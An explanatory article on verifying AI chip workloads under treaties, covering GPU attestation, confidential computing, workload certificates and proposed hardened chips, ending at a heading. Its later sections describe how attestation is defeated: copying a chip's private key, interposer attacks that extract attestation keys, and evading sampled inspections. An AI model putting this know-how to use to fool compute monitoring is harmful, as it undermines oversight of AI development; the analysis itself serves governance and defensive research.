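# Verifying what AI chips compute when physical attacks on them may leave no trace

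## How a chip attests to its work, and what that proves

In remote attestation, a computing device sends a distant party signed evidence of what the device is and which software it has loaded. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run most large AI models can now do this, and companies use it mostly to check that a rented machine will keep their data private. Writers on AI governance have proposed that a regulator or treaty partner could use the same evidence to check what someone else's AI chips are doing, rather than take the operator's word for it.

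At present, almost the only evidence of what AI chips compute is the operator's word. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set its own reporting threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined both, along with Britain's voluntary scheme. All three rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

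Suppose two states each agree to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations. One of them, the prover, operates a cluster of 10,000 AI chips, and the other, the verifier, wants to check it. The prover hands over a description of the run (its code, data, model and amount of computing), which is called the declared workload. It will not hand over the model itself or let foreign engineers move freely around the cluster.

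Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address this setting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. They require checks to work even against a state determined to conceal violations. They count security features inside the chips as one of six possible layers of verification. They think this layer could show a verifier the most, but that it also has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

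### The exchange, step by step

Attestation relies on keys and certificates that are set up before a verifier makes any request. Each chip has a pair of matched numbers, a private key and a public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot use the public key to produce one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes the device generating the pair itself, ideally inside a dedicated security module, and sharing only the public key. The protected part of the chip that holds the private key is called the root of trust. The manufacturer then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, provides a chain of such certificates that ends at its own certificate authority.

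The exchange then goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce *n*, a long random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip measures its software. To measure here means to hash: a hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint (384 bits long in NVIDIA's scheme), and changing a single character of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint. Call the resulting list of fingerprints *m*.
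3. The chip joins the two and signs them with its private key, σ = Sign(private key, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "followed by". It returns *m*, σ and its certificate.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's authority, and compares *m* with the measurements it expects from approved software.

The nonce keeps the prover from passing later checks by resending a saved answer. Because the signature covers *n*, an answer saved in January fails verification against February's nonce.

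For the last step, the verifier needs reference values and needs to know whether the manufacturer has withdrawn a certificate. NVIDIA runs online services for both, and another that does the whole check on a customer's behalf. These services are convenient for a bank that rents GPUs, but harder for rival states to rely on, because the chain of certificates ends at a company in one country. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges facing on-chip verification.

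A hash can be trusted only if the software that computes it can be trusted, so the chip has to start from sound code. Secure boot is meant to ensure this. When the chip starts, a small piece of code that the manufacturer fixed in hardware checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software and refuses to load it if the signature is bad. That software then checks the next piece, and so on. A verifier wants attestation as well, because secure boot only limits what can load, and software with a valid signature may well include old versions with known flaws. Attestation shows the verifier what actually loaded. Nothing checks the first piece of code, so everything later depends on the root of trust.

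The measurement describes software only at the moment of launch, so an operator who could reach into the machine's memory five minutes later could change the program while the signature stayed valid. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot enter, is meant to prevent this. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a TEE encrypts memory with keys that the machine's other software never has, uses hardware to detect interference with that memory, and produces the signed launch measurement. Using TEEs in practice is called confidential computing.

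Attestation on an AI server requires two chips from two companies. The main processor runs the user's program in a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated from the rest of the server, and the GPU extends that isolation to itself. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a confidential GPU needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host processor, so the verifier has to collect evidence from both chips. Intel, which makes one of the suitable processors, offers a service that checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

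(Governance writing also uses the word "attestation" more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which is a different thing from a chip's signature.)

### Authentic, accurate, complete

The verifier now has a valid answer from a chip in the prover's cluster. It wants to conclude that the statement is authentic (this chip made it) and that the declaration is accurate (the declared workload ran as described) and complete (nothing else ran). Discussions of attestation often conflate these claims, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

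Attestation is best at proving authenticity, as long as the private key has stayed inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection must prevent the key from being copied, since the prover could then sign false reports that look exactly like real ones. Even if the key is safe, the signature only shows that some genuine chip answered. It doesn't show which rack the chip sits in, or whether it is the chip the verifier meant to query. Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), touched on this in the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk. One challenge they had run into was tying separate components into one trusted system, so that nobody can relay a query to a different device or substitute one part for another.

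Ordinary attestation provides little evidence that a declaration of what a chip computed is accurate. According to NVIDIA, attestation proves that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that operates the chip, and the training program runs several layers above it. The firmware's hash is therefore the same whether the GPU is training the declared model, training an undeclared one or forecasting the weather.

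The main processor's evidence also covers the software that the confidential virtual machine loaded at launch. If the prover includes its training code in that software and both sides agree on the hash beforehand, the signature covers the code. But training code reads its data and settings after launch, so a run of the same program with ten times the data for ten times as long would have the same launch measurement. To close this gap, the measured software would have to record which code, data and model produced a result and sign the record, which is the idea behind a workload certificate. Baker and colleagues list the underlying task as an open research problem. Even when the verifier can trust the system software, it must still work out what the workload's code does and where the model and data are, and the prover may have disguised them.

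Counting operations runs into a similar problem. O'Gara and colleagues suggest on-chip meters whose readings are taken inside a TEE and signed with the chip's key. Adapting the performance counters already in today's GPUs would be the cheapest option, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a hostile operator, because the counters are accessible to firmware and exist for debugging. While measuring speed, Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential mode switches off NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools and restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers to prevent protected data from leaking through them. The mode that provides the signed evidence therefore also disables many of the existing tools for observing what the GPU did. A treaty meter would need a protected counter designed for the purpose.

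Attestation gives the least assurance about completeness. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured about 1.57 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on one NVIDIA B300 GPU multiplying large matrices in confidential mode. At that rate, ten thousand such chips would pass the 10²⁵-operation threshold in a little over seven days. If the prover left a tenth of the cluster out of its declaration, that tenth would pass it in about 74 days, and every chip the verifier challenged could still answer perfectly throughout. Real training is slower than a pure matrix benchmark, so these times are lower bounds, but they are short compared with the life of a treaty.

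A chip's attestations can also leave out periods of time. Valid answers on Monday and Friday don't prove what the chip ran on Wednesday, unless something ties the two answers together.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that a report on a training run is complete only if the verifier knows how the cluster was put together and which devices took part. Otherwise the prover can report selectively. No single component can supply this information, they explain, because a server's main processor detects its own local connections but may have no information about the wider layout, and network cards and switches have information only about their immediate neighbours. Baker and colleagues' framework likewise has separate goals for checking declared uses of computing and for ruling out undeclared uses, in both known and hidden data centres. A signed statement from a chip mostly helps with checking declared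 uses.

### When the owner is the suspect

All of this assumes that the hardware works as designed. That depends on who might want to break it, which is different under a treaty than in the market where confidential computing developed.

A company that rents cloud GPUs wants to keep its data from the provider's software and from other customers on the same machine. The company is the verifier and runs its own program inside the TEE. The provider holds the hardware and could in principle attack it in a laboratory, but it would risk its reputation for little gain. Asad and Grunseid include a person with physical access among those who could read unprotected data, but they say they take the protection as given and measure only its overhead.

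In the treaty example, the prover owns the machine, the building and the program inside the TEE, while the verifier has only a signature. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a change of threat model, because chip security has mostly protected users' secrets, whereas monitoring makes users possible attackers. They conclude that engineers need to retest existing components under the new assumption, since these would become much more attractive targets.

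To describe how hard such an owner would try to attack a chip, O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work on secure chips. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A state that breaks a treaty while remaining a party to it belongs in the covert category, so it will care about the trace an attack leaves as well as the price.

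Much of the later argument turns on four kinds of physical attack:

- A side channel is a physical effect of computing, such as power draw or timing, that reveals something about the computation, sometimes including a secret key. Observing one may leave no mark on the chip.
- A fault attack is a deliberate physical disturbance that makes a chip compute wrongly or skip a check, such as the signature check in secure boot.
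- Invasive probing means opening the chip to read or alter its circuits directly. It takes laboratory instruments such as electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which O'Gara and colleagues report are getting cheaper, and it usually does visible damage.
- An interposer is a device that sits on a connection between components and reads or changes the data passing through. The components at either end stay intact.

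O'Gara and colleagues define three kinds of hardware defense against physical attacks. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector detect an attack quickly and cheaply afterwards, but does not prevent it. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts to an attack, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the enclosure.

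Some writers use "tamper-proof" only for protection that no relevant attacker has the skills and money to defeat. RAND's guide to confidential computing uses the word more loosely, repeating a claim from a digital-asset company's homepage that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. Ansari argues that the right standard for a treaty is tamper-evident hardware, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That seems sensible against a covert cheat, provided that someone comes to inspect the hardware and the attack leaves evidence to find. Side-channel attacks may not leave any.

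### What today's GPUs can attest

NVIDIA brought confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The first software releases covered a single GPU at a time. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the H100 protected data moving between the processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A later mode gave one virtual machine a whole server of eight GPUs and four switches, and NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* rule out any other arrangement. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the design, adds that even this mode encrypts only the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. Someone able to intercept the links between GPUs, such as a prover who owns the server, might therefore read or alter the data they exchange.

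The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink as well, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists multi-GPU use for its B200 and B300 servers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s in one server with all of these protections switched on. Throughput fell by about 1 to 3% when serving models to users, provided the software was configured well, and by 10 to 13% in training. The training figure is the relevant one for a treaty about training runs, and an operator would notice a slowdown of that size but could tolerate it. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s in confidential mode, but a software fault kept them from running the same test on eight. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and they measured performance without trying to break the protections.

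The sources also disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that it is. *Confidential LLM Inference* predicted the same for Blackwell, without testing it. Yin and Wang maintain that the memory is unencrypted and sits behind an access-control firewall, and they cite the near-absence of any slowdown in memory traffic as consistent with this. A firewall may work just as well for a cloud customer worried about other software. The answer matters more to a verifier worried about a chip owner with a laboratory, because a firewall blocks requests that pass through the chip but does not encrypt the data in memory.

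The gap that matters more for the treaty example is in the wiring. Yin and Wang report that the user of a B300 server can check the evidence for the virtual machine, the mode and attestation report of each GPU, and the health of the links, but not the routing tables in the switches or the Fabric Manager, the host program that decides which GPUs connect to which. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its hardware can also attest switch firmware, but a firmware hash would not show which routes the operator has programmed. Yin and Wang call this part of the system host-trusted, and in the treaty example the host is the prover.

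With NVIDIA's newest generation, confidential computing on GPUs is no longer limited to a single server. At the CES trade show in 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack that works as one machine, and called it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the NVLink fabric. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it is in production. However, these are the manufacturer's descriptions and press accounts of them, not test results. When Nertney and Gilson presented NVIDIA's approach to the rack and to multi-node systems in June 2026, they still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system.

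A large training cluster spans many racks. Ten thousand Rubin GPUs would fill 139 of them, joined by an ordinary data-centre network. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's networking software can encrypt traffic end to end. This keeps eavesdroppers out, but a verifier can't use it to determine which racks took part in a run. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang measured traffic between servers. If everything worked as NVIDIA describes, the verifier could collect 139 valid statements, one per rack, but would need another way to find out whether the building contains a 140th rack.

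## The case for relying on hardened chips

Supporters of on-chip verification mostly accept that today's chips aren't ready for it. Their case is for chips that the industry could build within a few years. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, makes an early version of this case. The paper, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that much of the technology is already in everyday use. On-chip security keeps unauthorised apps off iPhones, lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and helps prevent cheating in online games. Because commercial versions aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who holds the hardware, the paper proposes a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre AI chip. It estimates that leading firms could make the module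 secure enough in 18 months to 4 years.

More than two years later, most of that work remains undone. In April 2026, Ansari listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research because it lacks working prototypes. Ansari also cited an estimate that, once metering is developed, it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

### Direct access to code and data

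Hardened chips are attractive mainly because they could make verification more precise. A verifier outside the chip has to infer what the chip did from power readings, network traffic or interviews with staff. Two training runs of the same model, one on novels and one on papers about viruses, may draw almost identical power. Software inside the chip could tell the runs apart by hashing the training data. Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks could eventually have the smallest margin of error of the six verification layers they describe.

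Direct access also helps with secrecy, because the check can run where the model already is and only the result has to be shared. A treaty partner might learn that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ operations without learning the model's size or design.

### Workload certificates

Ordinary attestation covers only the software present at launch. A workload certificate would cover the work itself. In the outline that Baker and colleagues give, the chip's approved system software produces one in three steps:

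1. The prover declares the workload in a fixed format. The declaration covers whether this is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets hold the model, the training data and the users' data. The code that the prover loads counts as its declaration of code.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code, the data passing through the chips, or both.
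3. The system software signs the outcome. This can be a verdict, or a log that the verifier tests later inside a TEE or on a cluster that both sides have secured.

Writing H for a hash, a stripped-down certificate for a training run might look like this:

Sign(private key, H(code) ‖ H(data) ‖ H(model before) ‖ H(model after))

A certificate for using the model would be:

Sign(private key, H(model) ‖ H(inputs) ‖ H(outputs))

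Shared fingerprints link the certificates into a chain. Suppose a company trains model A, trains it further into model B, and sells access to B. A's fingerprint appears at the end of the first training certificate and the start of the second, and B's fingerprint appears in the certificate for every answer B gives. The verifier can start from an answer and follow the chain back to the original code and data. If B's fingerprint matches no training certificate, a link is missing. The fingerprints don't reveal the data, so a verifier looking for forbidden material still has to test the data itself. The data's fingerprint then confirms that the prover supplied the right files.

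Checking is the hard step because the software can't assume that whatever leaves the cluster is the model. A prover could encode a forbidden model in harmless-looking output or generate training data inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that are hard to avoid. In training, for example, the model's weights (the numbers it learns) take part in operations that pool results across many chips.

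Limited versions of the idea are already under development. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe one from the company EQTY Lab. Keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software at launch, and a temporary key signs the code and data that arrive later. An auditor with the full logs can then check them against the signatures. Petrie and Aarne think such software could help while better hardware is being developed, but is probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

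A prover could also hand over nine certificates and keep back the tenth. The proposed remedy is permanent secure boot. If a chip can never run anything except approved system software, and that software certifies every workload, then no work happens without a certificate. The verifier still has to make sure that every certificate arrives, and Baker and colleagues give four ways of doing this:

- The chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that can only go up, for instance by burning microscopic fuses. It signs the count together with a fresh nonce, and the verifier compares it with the number received.
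- The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which empties when the power goes off. The verifier supplies a password at start-up, and the chip can return it later only if it has stayed on.
- Each certificate records how much computing the workload used, and the verifier adds up the amounts.
- The chip limits its own functions unless it receives confirmation, within a set time, that the certificates have arrived.

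The verifier can add up the computing as in a financial audit. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for 6.5 million, the prover has to explain the other 700,000. This works only if the verifier knows from another source how many chips there are and can rule out that the prover ran them faster than their rated speed.

A chip without the approved software could also exchange data with certified chips in the same cluster and log nothing. Baker and colleagues propose that each compliant chip require a certificate, signed by the verifier, from every chip it connects to. Alternatively, the main processor could list every member of the cluster in the workload certificate, which would reveal any addition or omission.

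### Proving that the approved firmware was always there

All of this fails if the prover can remove the approved firmware and restore it later. Hardware often has an option to turn off secure boot. Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that permanently removes this option, though they add that vendors who tried this left exploitable flaws.

A secure counter would instead record how long the chip ran without properly signed firmware. It would go up by one at every clock cycle in which that happened, and nobody could turn it back. On a chip with 1.5 billion cycles per second, one hour without the firmware would add 5.4 trillion to the count. A 64-bit counter would be big enough, since at this rate it would take almost 400 years to roll over to zero.

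With randomly timed queries, the verifier requests a firmware attestation at moments the prover can't predict and accepts only an answer that arrives faster than anyone could swap the firmware back. If a chip gets one query a day on average and runs other firmware for a whole week, the probability that it escapes notice is e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. The verifier needs a live connection, but operators often keep sensitive clusters off outside networks. Electricity meters could provide separate evidence that the chip ran continuously.

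Both methods still depend on the private key, since someone with a copy of it could sign a counter reading of zero.

### The flexHEG guarantee processor

The certificates described above come from the AI chip's own system software. AI chips are very complicated and their designs are trade secrets, so a suspicious state would find them hard to inspect. A proposal called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would move the checking to a second, much simpler processor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a series of reports commissioned by the British research funder ARIA.

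Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, with access to all instructions and data going in or out and to some of the chip's internal state. It could encrypt traffic so that only chosen devices could read it, and it could sign claims about the chip's work. Its design would be open source, so every party could examine it and compare it with the manufactured parts.

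A monitoring device in a spare slot could read the AI chip's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might feed it false readings. They prefer what they call an Interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions to reach the chip. The verifier can then treat the chip as a black box.

The closer the Interlock is to the chip, the more data it can observe and the faster it has to work. An H100 exchanges roughly 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own. They favour rebuilding the network card, which handles the slowest flow, because outside firms could do this without redesigning the GPU. But in a rack of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, the network cards carry only the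 traffic that leaves the rack, so the guarantee processor would again have to read the GPUs' memory to observe anything inside it.

Their most detailed example is counting training operations across many chips. Suppose a prover says that 20% of its cluster is training a model and the rest is serving users, when the whole cluster is working on one training run. Or suppose it declares several small runs that are really consecutive parts of one large run. A count for each chip would catch neither. Petrie and Aarne would instead attach the count to the data:

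1. The operator turns each AI chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Each Interlock creates a new session identifier for its chip and starts a log with the count at zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data, its Interlock attaches the whole log.
4. The receiving Interlock merges the incoming log with its own. It adds any chips it hasn't seen before and, for each chip, keeps the higher of the two counts.

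When chip *i* receives data from chip *j*, Lᵢ(*s*) becomes max(Lᵢ(*s*), Lⱼ(*s*)) for every chip *s* in either log. The total behind any piece of data is the sum of the log's entries.

Keeping a separate log entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so the log for a 10,000-chip cluster would be about 280 kilobytes, far smaller than the gigabytes that the chips exchange.

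A prover could also import the results of an earlier run as "outside data" and restart the count of operations. Petrie and Aarne would allow such data in only if an auditor had approved it, with the approval recorded by the data's hash, or after a long delay. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take at least 30 months.

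The scheme adds up the counts neatly, but it assumes that each Interlock already has a reliable count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking that count from the GPU's performance counters, the code it runs, or its power use. Ansari considers the counters the weakest source against a hostile operator. Ansari also notes that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, although one enclosure is easier to harden than a whole chip. The existing flexHEG prototype measures power and does not sit on the data path.

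### Thousands of security blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes avoiding a single point of failure by scattering thousands of small, independent circuits, called security blocks, across the AI chip. Each would control a minor but essential function, such as routing data left or right.

A block starts with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authorising body, and the authoriser returns a signed licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. If enough blocks stop, the chip's output becomes useless. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

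Normally a defender has to stop every attack while the attacker needs only one to work. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, since an attacker would have to defeat most of them on every chip without breaking the circuits around them. How far that helps depends on the attack:

| Attack | What the design offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | Each licence fits one random nonce | Depends on good random numbers |
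| Fault attack on the licence check | The attacker must disturb thousands of separate circuits | A method that works on all of them at once |
| Editing the circuits | Each chip needs thousands of edits, finer than most common tools can make | A state laboratory with better tools |
| Copying a secret key from the chip | The main design stores no secret key | Some backup designs do store secrets |
| Stealing the authoriser's key | Several parties must approve each licence | A thief who gets enough keys can license any affected chip |
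| A flaw or back door in the design | Audits, several block designs, and dismantling sample chips | Identical blocks share the same flaw |

Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret, billion-dollar, non-governmental project that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a nation state as the more ambitious case.

The larger limitation for a verifier is that the blocks control whether a chip runs but do not record what it runs. The licences cap the number of operations, but a licensed chip could use them on any model. Petrie leaves a signed log of computations to future work. Adding one would also remove one of the design's best features, which is that the blocks need no secrets. A block can check licences with a public key, but to sign reports it would need a secret of its own, which an attacker could try to copy.

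### Why tamper evidence might be enough

Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably break into today's best secure enclosures. They still think flexHEG could verify a treaty, because a violation large enough to matter would require tampering with many chips, and inspectors who examined a random sample would probably find a tampered one. A state that wants to stay in the treaty while cheating on it can't take that risk. In 2024, CNAS similarly called tamper evidence a relatively feasible next step that could be sufficient where occasional inspections are possible.

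The arithmetic is favourable. Let *f* be the share of chips that the prover has altered, *d* the chance that an inspector who examines an altered chip notices, and *n* the number of chips examined. Then, for a small sample from a large cluster:

P(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

In the same cluster of 10,000 chips, a prover with 1,000 altered chips would need at least 74 days to pass 10²⁵ operations. If every alteration is visible, inspectors who examine 44 chips at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one altered chip. With only 100 altered chips, they would have to examine about 450 for the same chance, but the secret run would take at least two years.

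The argument depends on tampering leaving a mark that inspectors can detect. If they notice half of the altered chips they examine, they need 90 samples instead of 44, which is a manageable increase. But if they notice none, they will never catch the prover, however many chips they examine. This could happen when an attacker reads a key through a side channel and leaves the chip intact.

The case for hardened chips also assumes that the prover has to tamper with chips one at a time. A firmware flaw might let the prover compromise thousands of chips without touching them, which is why Petrie and Aarne list protection against non-invasive attacks as a separate requirement. They also concede that a state that helps design or manufacture the hardware could plant a subtle weakness, and that this may be very hard to guard against with confidence. Inspectors looking for later alterations would find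 none, because the weakness was already there when the chip left the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the techniques for checking design and manufacture and finds that no single one gives enough protection.

### Reporting work and refusing it

A verifier can use certificates and operation counts to learn what a chip did. Similar hardware could stop a chip from doing forbidden work. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a mechanism that verifies which AI chips are connected could also limit how many may connect. This kind of enforcement goes back to the early flexHEG proposals. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for rules enforced on the device and for tamper detection that disables the chip.

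Baker and colleagues call a chip that refuses non-compliant workloads "compliance-locked". The lock's great advantage is that it would work even in data centres the verifier hasn't found. The verifier can't use certificates from 139 racks to learn about a 140th that sends none. But if the chips in the 140th need a licence to run, and their owner can't get one without showing certificates, the rack soon becomes useless. The verifier would first have to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters that have no lock.

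A chip that must refuse prohibited work needs stronger protection than one that only reports it. A report can still be useful if it exposes a violation months later, but a chip that refuses work has to withstand the attack as it happens, even from a state that has openly left the treaty and doesn't care what marks it leaves. Petrie and Aarne note that such a state could put thousands of experts to work on one chip and then repeat a successful method across its whole stock. For chips that refuse work, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get past the checks.

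Rules are also harder to update on a locked chip than on one that only reports. Updates can be voluntary on a reporting chip, because the attestation shows which version of the rules it used. A locked chip has to stop working if its rules are out of date, so it needs regular licences and a trustworthy clock or cycle counter. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. False alarms also do more harm on a locked chip, because a mistaken refusal can halt a data centre, whereas a mistaken report leads to questions for the operator.

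The same power to refuse could be abused, because whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips. Reporting hardware has also been misused. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which officials presented as a security device although it contained a back door to users' private data.

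Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve any change to the rules. They also discuss a minimum level of service that nobody could revoke, so that a dispute over licences would slow a country's chips without stopping them. But nobody could then repair a security flaw in that minimum version without the operator's cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which a small, known set of the prover's own chips issues the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would learn of every licence but could not veto any. The prover would still need spare licensing chips in secure storage, in case someone sabotaged the ones in use.

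## The case against trusting a chip its operator controls

The first argument against relying on hardened chips is that one way of cheating may leave no evidence for inspectors to find. The prover copies a chip's private key to an ordinary computer, which answers the verifier's challenges while the real chip runs whatever the prover likes.

### Why the message can't reveal a copied key

When a chip attests, it signs the verifier's nonce and the fingerprints of its software. The prover can see the nonce, because the verifier sends it, and can look up the right fingerprints, because approved software has the same ones everywhere. The design keeps only the private key from the prover.

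A key is a long number that can be copied exactly. The verifier checks whether a signature matches the public key, so a signature made with the copy passes just as one from the chip does. Better cryptography wouldn't change this. A longer key, for example, makes signatures harder to forge only for someone who doesn't have the key. The nonce proves only that someone with the key answered after the verifier sent the request, and an ordinary computer with the copied key can do that too.

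Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the same point:

odds of a copy after the answer = odds before × P(valid answer | copy) ÷ P(valid answer | no copy)

A perfect answer is almost certain whether or not the prover has copied a key, so it doesn't change the odds that the prover has. A verifier who starts with a 5% estimate should still hold it after ten thousand perfect answers. The same goes for everything else the key signs, including workload certificates and operation counts. To learn more, the verifier needs evidence other than the signed messages.

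The argument doesn't show that copying a key is easy. In discussing chips that report their location, O'Gara and colleagues list as an open research question how secure memory could keep chip owners from reading private keys.

### Three meanings of "undetectable"

KU Leuven, a Belgian university whose researchers helped break the memory protection of Intel and AMD servers in 2025, announced that the attack could work "without leaving any trace". It did not specify which checks would miss it. A verifier could look for traces in three places:

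- In the protocol, an attack is undetectable if every signed message is one that an honest chip could have sent.
- On inspection, it is undetectable if someone who examines the hardware afterwards finds no mark.
- In operation, it is undetectable if records of outages, crashes and missing chips show nothing unusual.

The verifier cannot detect the use of a copied key through the protocol. It might notice the copying itself, depending on how the prover did it. The table lists the traces that each kind of physical attack may leave, though these vary with the chip and the attacker's skill.

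| Attack | In the protocol | On inspection | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive side channel | None | Perhaps none on the chip, but getting close enough to measure may disturb seals or cooling parts | Time under measurement, perhaps away from the rack |
| Fault attack | None if it succeeds, but failed attempts may produce errors | From nothing to visible damage | Crashes and restarts |
| Invasive probing | None once the key is out | Usually visible damage | A chip that goes missing or never works again |
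| Device on a connection | None | The device while it is in place, and perhaps marks on nearby parts, but none on the chips | An outage for installation and removal |

An altered chip stays altered, so an inspector can find it months later. But a prover who only copies a chip's key can return the chip to its rack as soon as they have the key.

This weakens the inspection arithmetic, in which 44 random checks among 10,000 chips were almost certain to find at least one of 1,000 altered chips. Suppose the prover wants to copy 1,000 keys within a year and needs each chip in a laboratory for one day. On average, fewer than three chips would be away at any time. An inspector who picks 44 positions at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one empty, and the missing chip could simply be out for repair. If copying leaves no mark, a continuous record of where each chip has been would be more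 useful than occasional visits.

### The 2025 attacks on server processors

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of academics published three attacks on the confidential-computing features of server processors. In each, the researchers placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory. *Security Highlight* (2025), from the test-equipment maker Keysight, put the cost of the interposers in the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, those two attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on servers with the newer DDR5.

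| Attack | Research groups | Stated equipment cost | Affected protections | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | No more than $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

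All three attacks need physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also needs control of its operating system. An outsider would struggle to get both, but a prover who owns the data centre already has them.

Supporters of TEEs have often argued that such attacks need a laboratory and expensive instruments. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. They took keys from Intel machines that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status, so a verifier who insisted on the latest security updates would have accepted those machines.

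The researchers then used the stolen keys against NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without taking a key from the GPU itself. They passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection, and they presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own.

The attack worked because GPU attestation relies on the host processor. Intel's combined attestation service collects evidence from the processor and the GPU independently, and trusted software in the confidential virtual machine is supposed to link the two sets of evidence. With a copied processor key, an attacker can make ordinary software pass for a confidential virtual machine. The verifier then has genuine evidence from a GPU, but no reason to believe that the GPU is attached to the machine being checked.

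A prover with the processor's key can forge the processor's half of the evidence. That half is the more useful one for a treaty, because only it covers the prover's own training code.

### The chipmakers' reply

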